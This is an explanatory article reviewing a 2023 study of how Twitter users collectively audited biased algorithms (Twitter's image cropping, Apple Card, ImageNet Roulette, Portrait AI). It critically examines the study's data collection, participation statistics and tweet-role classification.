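# How everyday users share the work of auditing algorithms, in the 2023 study by Li, Kingsley, Eslami and colleagues

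## User-driven audits and the four cases studied

In an algorithm audit, the auditor repeatedly gives a system inputs and observes the outputs to work out how the system behaves and whom it may harm. Experts run most audits: academics, journalists, government agencies, or staff of the company that made the system. In a user-driven audit, ordinary users start and run the audit themselves, usually in public and without a central organiser.

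Much of the research on user-driven audits comes from Carnegie Mellon University, where Li, Kingsley and colleagues analysed 17,984 tweets about four systems for *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023). The systems were Twitter's automatic photo cropping, Apple's credit card, and the image programs ImageNet Roulette and Portrait AI.

### What experts miss

Expert audits have a solid record, and *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) traces two of them to chance discoveries during ordinary use. The researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advertisement for arrest records. She went on to show that Google displayed more of these advertisements beside names common among Black people than beside names common among white people. Joy Buolamwini found that face-analysis software failed to detect her face. She and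 Timnit Gebru then tested three commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph, and found that the programs got darker-skinned women wrong more often than white people.

Planned testing misses some harms that more effort alone would not catch. One product team spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in software that writes captions for images, but learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Auditors without the relevant background may not know where to look for a harm or recognise it when they see it. Other harms arise only when people use a system in ways its makers did not foresee. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, was producing racist and misogynistic messages in less than 24 hours. Hiring crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, brings in more testers but few new questions, because the researchers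 still write the tasks.

Shen and colleagues called the alternative "everyday algorithm auditing", which they defined as any way in which users detect, understand or question problematic machine behaviour during normal use. They studied 15 cases, four of them in depth, and identified a sequence of phases. In *initiation*, someone notices a troubling output. In *awareness raising*, other people learn about it. In *hypothesizing and testing*, users propose explanations and try inputs that could support or refute them. *Remediation* is any resulting change, such as press coverage, a lawsuit or a redesign. In practice, audits can skip phases, return to earlier ones or end early.

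The cases also suggest that how well users prove a problem has little to do with how much publicity it gets. Booking.com users showed that a review with the lowest mark on every question still gave a hotel 2.5 out of 10. Few people heard about this, though the company eventually lowered the minimum score to 1. Small businesses suspected Yelp, the review site, of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. They never proved it, but their campaign led to nearly 700 unsuccessful lawsuits and a great deal of press.

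How much evidence a complaint needs depends on what it alleges. When Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas", one instance was enough, because the software should never do that. Shen and colleagues call this instance-based auditing. A claim that a system favours one group needs comparison-based auditing, in which many results together show a statistical pattern. The complaints about Twitter's cropping and the Apple Card were both claims of this kind.

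DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, watched 23 participants look for biased results on Google Images while thinking aloud. The participants then kept a diary for 14 days, and some later met in small groups to discuss what they had reported. The diaries yielded 160 reports, 74 from everyday use and 86 from deliberate searching. Only 84 included any sign that an algorithm was responsible, so such reports need a lot of sorting.

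DeVos and colleagues describe three stages of a user-driven audit: finding inspiration for where to look, making sense of the result, and seeking a remedy. Personal experience shaped all three. One plus-size participant noticed which bodies were missing from the results for "group of people". Personal experience also led participants to disagree. After searching for "beautiful woman", one concluded that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone.

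### The 2023 study and its authors

These studies closely followed a few dozen people or a few episodes, so they could not show how the work is divided when thousands take part. To fill that gap, Li and colleagues asked what patterns users' participation follows, who contributes most (by number of tweets and by reach), and what roles the tweets play. They did so partly because they want to build tools for such audits.

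The paper has nine authors, with Rena Li and Sara Kingsley as joint first authors. Motahhare Eslami, also one of the nine, has a larger role in the wider line of research than in this paper. Eslami was co-senior author, with Kenneth Holstein, of *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, and the last-named author of the diary study. Before that, Eslami led studies of how people reason about the hidden algorithms behind Facebook's news feed and rating sites.

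The team chose highly visible cases with deliberately different origins, so the label "user-driven audit" fits some better than others. Twitter's cropping is the closest fit.

### Twitter image cropping

From 2018, Twitter used a machine-learning model to crop large photos into previews. The model, trained on eye-tracking data, gave each point in a photo a saliency score, which predicted how likely people were to look there. The software then cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

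On Friday 18 September 2020, Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the video-conferencing program Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Madland's screenshot showed both men, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland. He flipped the picture so that the two changed sides, and the preview still showed him.

The best-known test came a day later, from the programmer Tony Arcieri. According to MyJoyOnline's *Twitter looking into racial bias in tweet image previews*, Arcieri posted two long, narrow images. The first had Mitch McConnell, the white Republican leader of the US Senate, at the top and Barack Obama at the bottom, with a white gap between them. The second swapped their positions. Because of the gap, no preview could include both faces, so the software had to crop to one. Both previews showed McConnell, so position did not decide the crop.

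Users then proposed rival explanations, including that McConnell's red tie drew the crop. Arcieri swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. Höppner (2020), in *Is Twitter's image-cropping feature racist?*, reported for the German broadcaster DW that Obama appeared only when Arcieri inverted the picture's colours. Another user tried a photograph of Obama with a brighter, higher-contrast smile, which reversed the result every time, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020).

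The swaps were sensible experiments because each changed one thing and tested one explanation. But the inverted colours and the brighter smile both suggest that contrast was the cause, and no number of swaps with the same two men can show how the software treats Black and white people in general. DW's own trials had the opposite result. The preview left out the white man both with the footballers Jérôme Boateng and Bastian Schweinsteiger and with the actors Will Smith and Tom Cruise.

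Twitter responded between 19 and 21 September, within days of the first tweet. Li and colleagues date the response inconsistently, and neither date is right. Their findings section says the company apologised on 18 September, the day of the first tweet, while their case history mentions the apology directly after a company blog post of 1 October. Twitter's spokeswoman, Liz Kelley, thanked Arcieri and the other testers, so she must have replied after Arcieri's test on 19 September. Silicon Republic's *Twitter investigating possible racial bias in photo previews* (2020) quoted the company's statement on 21 September, the same day as The Guardian's *Twitter apologises for 'racist' image-cropping algorithm* (2020).

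The Irish Times' *Twitter apologises for its ‘racist’ image cropping algorithm* reprinted a statement from Twitter that was barely an apology. The company said that it had tested for bias before release, had found none, and had "more analysis to do". The journalists supplied the word "apologised". In its 1 October post, *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), Twitter conceded that it should have published its tests and done better at anticipating harm, but again did not explicitly apologise.

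That post also described the original tests, in which staff joined two faces in one image, noted which face contained the highest-scoring point, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so a modest preference for one group could easily go unnoticed.

Three Twitter researchers then ran a much larger version. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, took photographs of celebrities from the open database Wikidata, joined random pairs from two groups side by side, and recorded the winner 10,000 times for each pairing. Their yardstick was demographic parity, under which each group should win about half the time. Formally, the model has a disparate impact on group *a* relative to group *b* if

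P(chosen | *a*) / P(chosen | *b*) ≤ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small allowance. In Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the company gave the results as distances from an even split. White people beat Black people by 4 points, which means winning about 54% of the time and a ratio of roughly 0.85. The lean was 7 points among women and 2 among men. Women beat men by 8 points.

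Users were right about which race the crop favoured, but their most famous example made the difference look much larger than it was. Some had also complained that the crop favoured men, when measurements showed that it favoured women. Yee and colleagues also explain how a 54–46 split can look like a rule. The software uses only the top-scoring point, so a tiny difference in score between two faces can decide which one is shown. Everyone who uploads the same picture gets the same crop, so a thousand repeats of the Obama and McConnell image count as one observation.

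Yee and colleagues suspect that contrast is a cause, but call their evidence inconclusive. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining them in pairs, the disparity among men reversed in favour of Black men. One Twitter user had run 92 trials with faces on a plain white background, and the crop also favoured Black people in those. Yee and colleagues insist that none of this excuses the disparity. They also checked the complaint that previews focused on women's bodies, and found that at most 3 crops in 100 for either gender missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports jersey.

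They advised dropping the automatic crop anyway, because even perfect parity would leave software deciding how people appear. By May 2021, Twitter's phone apps showed photos of standard proportions in full. Li and colleagues write that the company removed the algorithm altogether that month, but Twitter itself said only that it had reduced its reliance on the algorithm and that further changes would follow.

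The case is also evidence against one of the team's reasons for treating all four episodes as user-driven audits, that the harms "could only be detected within authentic, situated contexts" of use. Tests on random pairs of celebrity photographs revealed the racial lean with no users present, though users had supplied the reason to look again with a large enough sample.

### Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. On 7 November David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web-programming framework Ruby on Rails and had a large following, tweeted that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. The couple filed joint tax returns, and she had the higher credit score. Staff told Hansson that nobody could discuss the assessment and that it was "just the algorithm". Other customers, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar experiences.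 Two days after the first tweet, New York State's Department of Financial Services said it would investigate.

Goldman Sachs replied that it did not collect or consider an applicant's gender or marital status. A model can still disadvantage women without using gender as an input, through other information that correlates with it, but users had little means of showing that this one did. Anyone could test Twitter's cropping in seconds for free, whereas a married couple had to apply for credit to test the Apple Card, at some risk to their credit rating. The evidence therefore consisted mostly of testimonies, each reporting a single output from inputs that no other user could inspect or vary. This made the case closer to a mass complaint than an audit, if an audit means repeatedly submitting inputs and observing the outputs.

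In 2021 the department reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, and it blamed the problems on poor management of the card's release. Li and colleagues quote at length a critic who was not convinced, Liz O'Sullivan, who wrote in TechCrunch that she had "no doubt" the algorithm discriminated. She argued that the department's method, which was only partly published, fell far short of the standards of modern algorithm auditors. She also acknowledged that researchers lacked the models and data needed to validate the charge, so her criticism of the method is better supported than her conclusion about the algorithm. Users continued to report unequal limits, and when the 2023 team asked the state for its records, the team received nothing that would let it check the department's finding.

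### ImageNet Roulette

Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, both artists and researchers, built ImageNet Roulette to expose bias in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train image-recognition software. The work began as a physical exhibit in March 2019 and went online in mid-September. Visitors uploaded a picture of themselves, a friend or a public figure, and the program marked each face and attached a label from the collection. Some labels were racist or sexist, and users posted them on Twitter, often with a joke or an expletive. Crawford and Paglen closed the site on 27 September, satisfied that it had made its point. Li and colleagues credit the project, and the attention it drew, with the removal of about 600,000 images from ImageNet.

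In this case, the creators already knew the answer before anyone used the project. Shen and colleagues also count it as an everyday audit, though one of the less organic ones, and stress that users chose their own photographs and built on one another's findings. That is a fair description of the testing, but it does not mean that users raised the alarm, and the deletions owe at least as much to the creators' design as to the users.

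### Portrait AI

Portrait AI, apparently made by one developer, came out as a phone app around February 2020 and has had more than a million installations on Android. At first it redrew a user's photo as an 18th-century European painting. Around May 2020, some users began pointing out on Twitter that it turned people of colour into white people.

No celebrity took up the complaint and few journalists covered it. The developer added a note to the app's description, apologising to people of colour, explaining that the model had been trained mostly on portraits of Europeans, and promising a fix "soon". The fix had still not appeared when the 2023 paper came out. Li and colleagues write that the operator had not directly addressed the problem, which seems inconsistent with the apology they quote.

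Most people posted their portraits because they liked them or found them funny, not to audit the app, and they said little or nothing about bias. But in a collection of tweets, a portrait shared for fun can look much like one posted as evidence, so a count of "auditors" in this case will include people who never thought of themselves as testing the app.

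## Who took part, and whether single tweets mattered

### How the team collected the tweets

Any count of who took part in an audit depends on which tweets the researchers found. Li and colleagues chose keywords, phrases and hashtags such as "Twitter Cropping", partly from press articles, and searched for them with snscrape, a program that returns the addresses of matching tweets. According to the team's web page *Python script*, they also based the search dates partly on news articles, but widened them slightly to catch early and late tweets. One script then fetched each tweet's text, its likes and retweets, and a number identifying its conversation. Another looked up any tweets that these referred to, then any that those referred to, and so on. In total, the team collected 33,597 tweets.

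Many of the tweets had nothing to do with the audits. One consisted of a link and the words "Absolutely obsessed with this". To remove such tweets, the team built a classifier, a program that learns from hand-labelled examples how to label the remaining data. Four people labelled 500 tweets as relevant or irrelevant, discussing the definition of relevance as they went. Their agreement score was 0.848, above the 0.70 they required, though people who talk while they label will agree more often than people who work alone. They then divided another 700 tweets among themselves to label. The team trained the classifier on 840 of these 1,200 tweets and kept 360 for testing. The classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. Its inputs were the length of each tweet and its single words, word pairs and word triples.

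The classifier matched the human labels 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of tweets on which the labels agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each labeller's labels were shuffled at random among the tweets. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If relevant and irrelevant tweets are about equally common, p_e is about 0.5, so 88% accuracy gives (0.88 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.76, close to the reported figure. Accuracy alone can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of the tweets were relevant, a program that labelled every tweet relevant would be right 95% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

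The classifier discarded 15,613 tweets (46%) and kept 17,984. It was 88% accurate, so it probably misclassified around 4,000 of the original tweets. Such errors have little effect on a rough picture of when people tweeted, but they inflate the number of people who seem to have posted only once. Someone who posted twice would be counted as posting once if the classifier wrongly discarded one tweet, or if one tweet didn't contain the search keywords. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their search may have missed relevant tweets.

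The dataset also lacks any tweets that people had deleted before the team began building it. According to Li, Kingsley and colleagues' *Dataset Card for Participation and Division of Labor in User-driven Audits*, the team started in September or October 2020, about a year after the peaks of the ImageNet Roulette and Apple Card cases.

### Three bursts and a trickle

| Case | Tweets | Participants | Busiest day | Tweets that day | Share of the case's tweets | Participants who posted more than once |
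|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 11,323 | 10,160 | 21 September 2020 | 3,378 | 30% | 5.87% |
| ImageNet Roulette | 2,813 | 2,286 | 18 September 2019 | 617 | 22% | 13.69% |
| Portrait AI | 1,440 | 1,226 | 9 January 2021 | 102 | 7% | 10.28% |
| Apple Card | 2,408 | 1,687 | 11 November 2019 | 595 | 25% | 12.66% |

In three of the cases, a single day accounts for between a fifth and a third of all the tweets. The cropping case peaked three days after Colin Madland's first tweet, and the Apple Card case four days after David Heinemeier Hansson's. ImageNet Roulette peaked around the time it went online. The peak day's share is slightly inflated for the cropping case, because the team followed it for only ten weeks and the others for 20 to 26 months. But a longer window would have added few tweets if activity declined as it did in the other two cases.

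Portrait AI had no such burst. Its busiest day, with 102 tweets, came eight months after the first tweet in the dataset. Li and colleagues write that the peak took over a year, which does not fit the dates they report. They suggest that tweeting about the other three cases surged because celebrities and public figures joined in, and fell off because institutions responded to the complaints. They may be right, but interest in most subjects on Twitter fades within days whether or not anyone responds, and the study doesn't compare these cases with an ordinary controversy.

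Depending on the case, between 86% and 94% of participants posted only once. The team's figures imply that the rest wrote a disproportionate share of the tweets, about 16% in the cropping case, 24% for Portrait AI, 30% for ImageNet Roulette and 39% for Apple Card. In the Apple Card case, about one account in eight posted more than once, and the most prolific of these was a bot that combined headlines from conservative American news outlets.

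A "participant" here is an account that posted at least one tweet. This excludes people who only liked tweets, though there were probably far more of them. The cropping tweets drew 695,094 likes, about 61 per tweet.

Most participants do not seem to have talked to one another. The median conversation in every case contained one tweet. The mean was between 1.08 and 1.26 in the other three cases but 12.82 in the cropping case, with a standard deviation of 129, so a few enormous threads must have contained much of the cropping discussion. This may reflect a real difference, since users were replying to tests they could repeat on the spot. It may also come from the data collection. A different researcher had gathered the cropping tweets earlier, with slightly different scripts, and a procedure that picked up more replies would produce bigger conversations. Li and colleagues believe the change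 made no substantial difference, but they do not report a check. Because the cropping case supplies 63% of all the tweets, it would be unwise to pool the four cases.

### Producers and broadcasters

To find the top contributors, the team ranked the accounts in each case in two ways. The ten that posted the most tweets are the *content producers*, and the ten whose tweets drew the most likes and retweets in total are the *content broadcasters*. The number of tweets is a crude proxy for work done, because someone who runs dozens of trials and reports them in one tweet ranks below someone who posts two tweets containing only swearing. Even the top producers did not always tweet much. Given the reported averages and standard deviations, the ten Portrait AI producers cannot have averaged more than about nine tweets each, nor the ten for ImageNet Roulette more than about 13.

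Li and colleagues found "a clear division" between producers and broadcasters. In each of the ImageNet Roulette, Portrait AI and Apple Card cases, only one account appeared on both lists. Kate Crawford came second on both for ImageNet Roulette, while Hansson was the second most prolific account in the Apple Card case and had the most engagement. The paper does not report the overlap for the cropping case, but it can be worked out from the dataset, which marks the accounts on each list and is available to anyone who shares their contact details.

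Even one name shared between the ten accounts that posted most and the ten that drew the most engagement is far more than chance would give. If posting a lot had nothing to do with drawing engagement, two lists of ten from about 2,000 accounts would share 0.05 names on average. It is also no coincidence that two of the three shared accounts belonged to the people who started the case.

The two groups do differ in how many followers they have:

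| Case | Producers: median followers | Producers: mean | Broadcasters: median followers | Broadcasters: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter cropping | 839 | 7,069 | 7,374 | 42,460 |
| ImageNet Roulette | 11,149 | 31,027 | 421,517 | 336,700 |
| Portrait AI | 588 | 4,079 | 4,718 | 9,116 |
| Apple Card | 2,721 | 892,759 | 123,054 | 2,133,274 |

The medians are more representative than the means, because one huge account can greatly raise the mean of a group of ten. The median Apple Card producer had under 3,000 followers, although the mean was close to 900,000. By the median, broadcasters had between 8 and 45 times as many followers as producers. The two groups had similar numbers of experts. The team labelled an account an expert if its profile showed a relevant research or technical background, and counted 18 experts among the 40 producers and 17 among the 40 broadcasters.

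Comparisons with everyone else are less reliable. The paper reports an average of 211 followers for Apple Card accounts outside the top ten producers, but this figure presumably describes a sample, and the paper does not explain how the team chose it. The average for all of these accounts must be above 7,000, because they include nine of the ten top broadcasters, who together had at least 12 million followers.

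Li and colleagues divide users into producers and broadcasters, and suggest that a user-driven audit "may require both types of users to be successful". The data cannot support this, because any collection of tweets will have a top ten users by number of tweets and a top ten by engagement. The Portrait AI audit had both types and led to nothing. Testing the idea would require audits that lacked either prolific posters or well-connected ones, which cannot be identified by ranking users.

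The follower gap is weak evidence too. As the team points out, people with more followers get more likes, so a list ranked by likes will favour them. The team also counted followers when it analysed the data, sometimes years after the event. Because a viral tweet can bring its author new followers, some of the gap may be a result of the broadcasters' success. The study defines an "influencer" as any account with more than 1,000 followers, which includes many people who are not celebrities.

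### The slacktivism argument

Li and colleagues argue that single tweets mattered, though they accept that a person who reacts to a biased algorithm with one angry tweet could be called a "slacktivist." The word is a dismissive one for people whose gestures of support, such as sharing a post, take very little effort and supposedly change almost nothing.

Li and colleagues found that nearly everyone posted just once, often only to express a feeling. They argue that one such tweet probably has little effect, but thousands of them show that people are outraged, reach all the posters' followers and help make the subject trend on Twitter. That attention draws in journalists, regulators or the company itself, one of which then takes action. In their account, the crowd creates the pressure, while influencers and experts publicize the issue and guide the effort.

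In the paper, the team presents most of this as its belief. Sara Kingsley makes stronger claims in her 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. She suggests in one heading that many people posting one tweet each "Might Do More Than A Comprehensive Statistical Audit", and concludes beneath it that "many users sharing only one tweet can lead to an intervention". She adds that participation in these audits "defied common notions about Slacktivism".

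The study establishes that most people posted once, but it offers much less evidence on whether those single tweets mattered. The team collected no data on trending topics and did not ask journalists or officials what had influenced them. The team acknowledges in the limitations section that descriptive figures "cannot definitively identify any causes" of the levels of participation. A claim about what the participation achieved would need stronger evidence than these figures.

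Most participants posted only once in all four audits, including the one that got no response. Kingsley attributes this pattern to three cases, all of which led to some action. But the paper's figures show that about 90% of Portrait AI participants also posted a single tweet, and the app's developer fixed nothing. Portrait AI drew almost as many likes as ImageNet Roulette (46,429 against 46,698) from half as many tweets. This shows that brief engagement from a large number of people is not enough to get a response. It does not show that outrage is useless, because most of those likes were probably for the portraits.

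Portrait AI had no burst of complaints, no celebrities and little press coverage, and with only one unsuccessful case, it is impossible to tell which absence mattered. The team chose all four cases partly because they were highly visible, which excluded the many complaints that went unnoticed. A study of famous successes cannot show whether thousands of one-tweet campaigns fail for each that succeeds. The Yelp and Booking.com cases also fit the theory badly, since the well-publicised campaign failed and the obscure one succeeded.

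### What prompted the responses

The crowd can have caused a response only if enough of its tweets came first. The ImageNet deletions, which Li and colleagues credit to ImageNet Roulette, don't meet this condition. On 17 September, the day before the tweets peaked, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) announced the removal of 600,040 images in *Towards Fairer Datasets*. They had begun their project on 1 September 2018, six months before even the physical exhibit opened, and had submitted their technical report for review in August. *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (Barber, 2019) reported that they had already taken most of ImageNet's images offline in January. Trevor Paglen told Barber that it was surprising to see so much of the data disappear "without anybody saying anything".

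Users who tweeted their labels made the problem better known, but they did not start ImageNet's clean-up. The paper bases its account on an article in The Art Newspaper, Ruiz (2019), *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*. The headline credits the art project, and Ruiz notes that the announcement came five days after Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition on the same theme in Milan, so publicity may have affected its timing. But Ruiz also reports that the ImageNet team had been working on the problem for a year. Princeton's own account, Sharlach (2020), *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*, credits the art project only with bringing "increased attention" to the issue. ImageNet eventually removed 2,702 categories of people, more than the 1,593 it had first labelled unsafe. The higher number is not a sign of outside pressure either, because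 the original announcement had already described a further filter for labels, such as "philanthropist", that no photograph can show.

In the Apple Card case, Hansson's thread clearly prompted the regulator's response. Linda Lacewell, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, wrote in a blog post that she read the thread on the morning of Saturday 9 November and replied that the department would look into the algorithm. The post is quoted in *New York probing Apple Card for alleged gender discrimination after viral tweet* (Thorbecke, 2019). A spokeswoman confirmed the investigation the same day, according to ABC11's *New York regulator vows to investigate Apple Card for sex bias* (2019). The busiest day on Twitter came two days later, so many of the tweets in the dataset must have been reactions to the investigation, or to news reports about it, rather than causes of it.

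Lacewell names one person's thread, Hansson's, as the reason for acting. Hansson was among the least typical participants in the dataset. He posted repeatedly and got more engagement than anyone else. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) also traces the public attention to Hansson, and singles out Apple's co-founder, Steve Wozniak, among the people who replied. Within days of the two men's complaints, Goldman Sachs had raised both wives' credit limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing, a change the report places "in the aftermath of media scrutiny". Apple's fame probably helped as well. Fortune (2019) remarked that people care much more about a story when it involves Apple.

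The crowd may still have had some influence. Thorbecke reports that scores of people had replied to Hansson with similar stories, and many such replies give a regulator more reason to suspect a pattern than a single complaint does. Likes and retweets may also have brought the thread to Lacewell's attention. Both possibilities are consistent with what Li and colleagues believe, but so is the simpler explanation that a regulator noticed because a well-known programmer with a large following accused a famous company of sexism.

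The cropping case best supports their argument. KRDO's *Twitter says its image-cropping algorithm was biased, so it’s ditching it* reported that "numerous tweets" had led the company to study its algorithm. The complaints began with a PhD student and a programmer, not a celebrity, and people made them on Twitter itself. Even so, much of the crowd tweeted too late to prompt the company's first response. Twitter had replied by 21 September, the busiest day, and WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* describes that reply as an answer to the test with Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell. Some of that day's tweets may have been reactions to the reply, and several in the dataset just link to The Guardian's report of it.

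Twitter's later change to its cropping owed a good deal to the large-scale test by Yee and colleagues, the sort of study that Kingsley, in a heading, compares unfavourably with tweets. Rumman Chowdhury, a director of software engineering at Twitter, said that the company had weighed the speed and consistency of automatic cropping against the risks the research had found. The BBC's *Twitter finds racial bias in image-cropping AI* quotes her conclusion that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people". The tweets led Twitter to carry out this statistical audit, which gave it grounds to change the product.

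## The five roles that tweets played

Nearly everyone in these audits posted only once, so Li and colleagues studied the division of labour by looking at the role each tweet played. They identified five roles: hypothesizing, evidence collection, amplification, contextualization and escalation. They treated every relevant tweet as pointing out a harm, so they did not count that as a separate role.

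### How the team labelled the tweets

The two lead authors and two undergraduate research assistants developed the roles while labelling a random sample of 1,800 tweets. They took some ideas from the audit phases that Shen and colleagues had described, and others from the tweets. After all four had labelled 400 tweets, they discussed the ones they disagreed about and settled the definitions. Once they had finished 900, two of them labelled the other 900. No tweet could have more than one role.

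The team then trained a classifier on 1,260 of these tweets and kept 540 for testing. Like the relevance filter, it was a support vector machine, but it also used punctuation and word patterns with gaps, which can match phrases whose middle words vary. The classifier matched the human labels 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.849, and the team used it to label all 17,984 tweets.

### What each role covers

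A *hypothesizing* tweet suggests either a cause of the algorithm's behavior (theoretical hypothesizing) or a test that could help explain it (experimental hypothesizing). In a theoretical example, one user blamed ImageNet Roulette's labels on the way most AI merges data from many people. In an experimental example, someone who had seen the pictures of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell proposed pairing each man with a copy of himself in a different skin tone. This is a better experiment than swapping the men's ties, because the two faces in each pair would differ only in skin tone.

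In *evidence collection*, a user posts a result or a personal experience that bears on a hypothesis. In the Apple Card case, the evidence was testimony. One customer reported that their credit limit was 25% higher than their wife's, although she had the same income and a higher credit score. In the other three cases, the evidence was mostly pictures. People testing Twitter's cropping tended to use photos of celebrities and politicians, often the same ones, which made it easier to compare results. People using ImageNet Roulette and Portrait AI usually uploaded photos of their own faces. One reported that ImageNet Roulette had labelled them a clown and a buffoon.

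*Amplification* spreads information about the audit. Some users tagged people they thought should see a thread, and others linked to news articles. Still others answered newcomers' questions. For example, when someone asked what site people were using to label their photos, another user named ImageNet Roulette.

*Contextualization* places the audit in its wider social, technical or cultural setting. One Portrait AI user defended the developer by arguing that there are few classic portraits of people of colour to train a model on. The role also includes criticism of the audit itself. One user reading the cropping tests wrote that everyone in the thread was "hopelessly probing an algorithm they don't understand", but in the same tweet called this "dope" and very human.

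Li and colleagues give another example of such criticism from the Apple Card data, but the tweet probably has nothing to do with the Apple Card. The user complains about someone "playing the 'censorship! Bias!' card" against Apple, and adds that "anyone can find DC any # of other ways". The dispute seems to be about whether Apple was hiding Washington, DC, perhaps on its maps. The tweet contains the words "Apple", "bias" and "card", which would explain how it got through the keyword search and the relevance filter.

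*Escalation* is an emotional reaction to what the audit has revealed. These tweets are usually short, with slang, swearing, emojis or jokes. One example is "Bruh why use PortraitAI when you can just paint yourself". Li and colleagues accept that the tweets add no direct evidence, but argue that they make the audit more visible and help participants feel part of a community.

### How one role can lead to another

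In the cropping case, evidence led to a hypothesis and then to more evidence. Tony Arcieri's pictures of Obama and McConnell prompted the red-tie theory, which Arcieri then tested. Shen and colleagues describe users then testing other explanations with different backgrounds, cartoon characters and dogs. Amplification can start a similar chain, since someone who learns of ImageNet Roulette can try it.

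Li and colleagues plotted each role's share of the tweets day by day. All five roles appeared over the course of each case, and the team saw no sign that some came early and others late. This agrees with the earlier finding that audits do not go through their phases in a fixed order.

The result is convincing only for the common roles. ImageNet Roulette had about four hypothesizing tweets in 26 months, too few to show when people hypothesize. Daily figures would also miss a sequence that took only a few hours, and a test and its replies could easily happen that quickly.

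The team speculates that amplification encourages people to contribute in other ways, but it did not trace which tweets prompted which others. It could at least partly check this with the conversation numbers it collected, by looking at whether evidence tends to follow amplification within a thread.

### How the mix differed between cases

The first four columns of figures are the classifier's results as Li and colleagues report them. The last two combine the cases in different ways.

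| Role | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card | All tweets pooled | Average of the four cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesizing | 5.69% | 0.14% | 0.49% | 0.29% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Evidence collection | 9.68% | 52.44% | 72.50% | 3.65% | 20.6% | 34.6% |
| Amplification | 4.66% | 30.61% | 17.57% | 85.05% | 20.5% | 34.5% |
| Contextualization | 8.09% | 3.34% | 1.11% | 10.63% | 7.1% | 5.8% |
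| Escalation | 69.21% | 13.30% | 8.13% | 0.33% | 46.4% | 22.7% |
| Total | 97.33% | 99.83% | 99.80% | 99.95% | 98.3% | 99.2% |

The percentages in the cropping column add up to nearly three percentage points less than 100%, a gap of about 300 tweets that is too large to come from rounding. The team allowed each tweet "at most one" role, so the missing tweets may have had none, but the paper does not explain the gap.

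Li and colleagues suggest amplification dominated the Apple Card case because the press covered it throughout, which gave people plenty of articles to share. For ImageNet Roulette, they think people already knew about the bias and wanted to see it for themselves.

The 72.5% figure for Portrait AI mostly counts people who were just posting pictures of themselves. Sara Kingsley notes in her summary of the work by Li and colleagues that most of them did not claim the app was biased. Some of the pictures may still be useful evidence to a researcher who collects them, but the people who posted them were not offering them as evidence.

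The team finds it "not entirely clear" why escalation was so common in the cropping case. One possible reason is that slightly different scripts collected the cropping tweets. Those scripts may have picked up more replies, and many replies to a popular tweet are short reactions.

### Did emotion mark all four audits?

Escalation looks like the main activity in these audits or a secondary one, depending on how the cases are combined. Pooling all the tweets gives

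(0.6921 × 11,323 + 0.1330 × 2,813 + 0.0813 × 1,440 + 0.0033 × 2,408) / 17,984 ≈ 8,336 / 17,984 ≈ 46%.

Giving each case equal weight instead yields

(69.21% + 13.30% + 8.13% + 0.33%) / 4 ≈ 23%.

For evidence collection, the same two calculations give 21% and 35%, so the two roles change places.

The cropping case accounts for 63% of the tweets and 94% of the escalation, so the pooled figures largely describe that one case. In the other three cases combined, only 7.5% of tweets were escalation. Escalation's share ranges from 0.33% to 69.21% across the four cases, and none is close to the equal-weight average of 23%. The separate columns for each case are more informative than either summary.

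Escalation made up 13% of tweets about ImageNet Roulette, 8% of those about Portrait AI and about 0.3% of those about the Apple Card (roughly eight tweets). These figures do not support the team's statement that all four cases contained "a large number of tweets focusing on emotional expression".

Li and colleagues reach their conclusion by also counting amplification as emotional expression. This raises the shares to 74% for the cropping case, 44% for ImageNet Roulette, 26% for Portrait AI and 85% for the Apple Card. The Apple Card audit goes from the least emotional of the four to the most, mainly because people linked to news articles. Some of them were no doubt angry, but the team defines amplification in terms of sharing information, and a tweet with only a headline and a link is poor evidence of its author's feelings.

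The paper also describes the typical participant as someone who posted a single tweet, "most often" an escalation tweet. That is true of the cropping case, but evidence collection was the most common role for ImageNet Roulette and Portrait AI, and amplification was the most common for the Apple Card.

Li and colleagues suggest that amplification and escalation are especially important for getting a response. Portrait AI offers some support for this, since its developer fixed nothing and it had the lowest combined share of the two. But people can link only to articles that already exist, so a high share of amplification may be a result of press coverage rather than a cause of it.

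### How far to trust the labels

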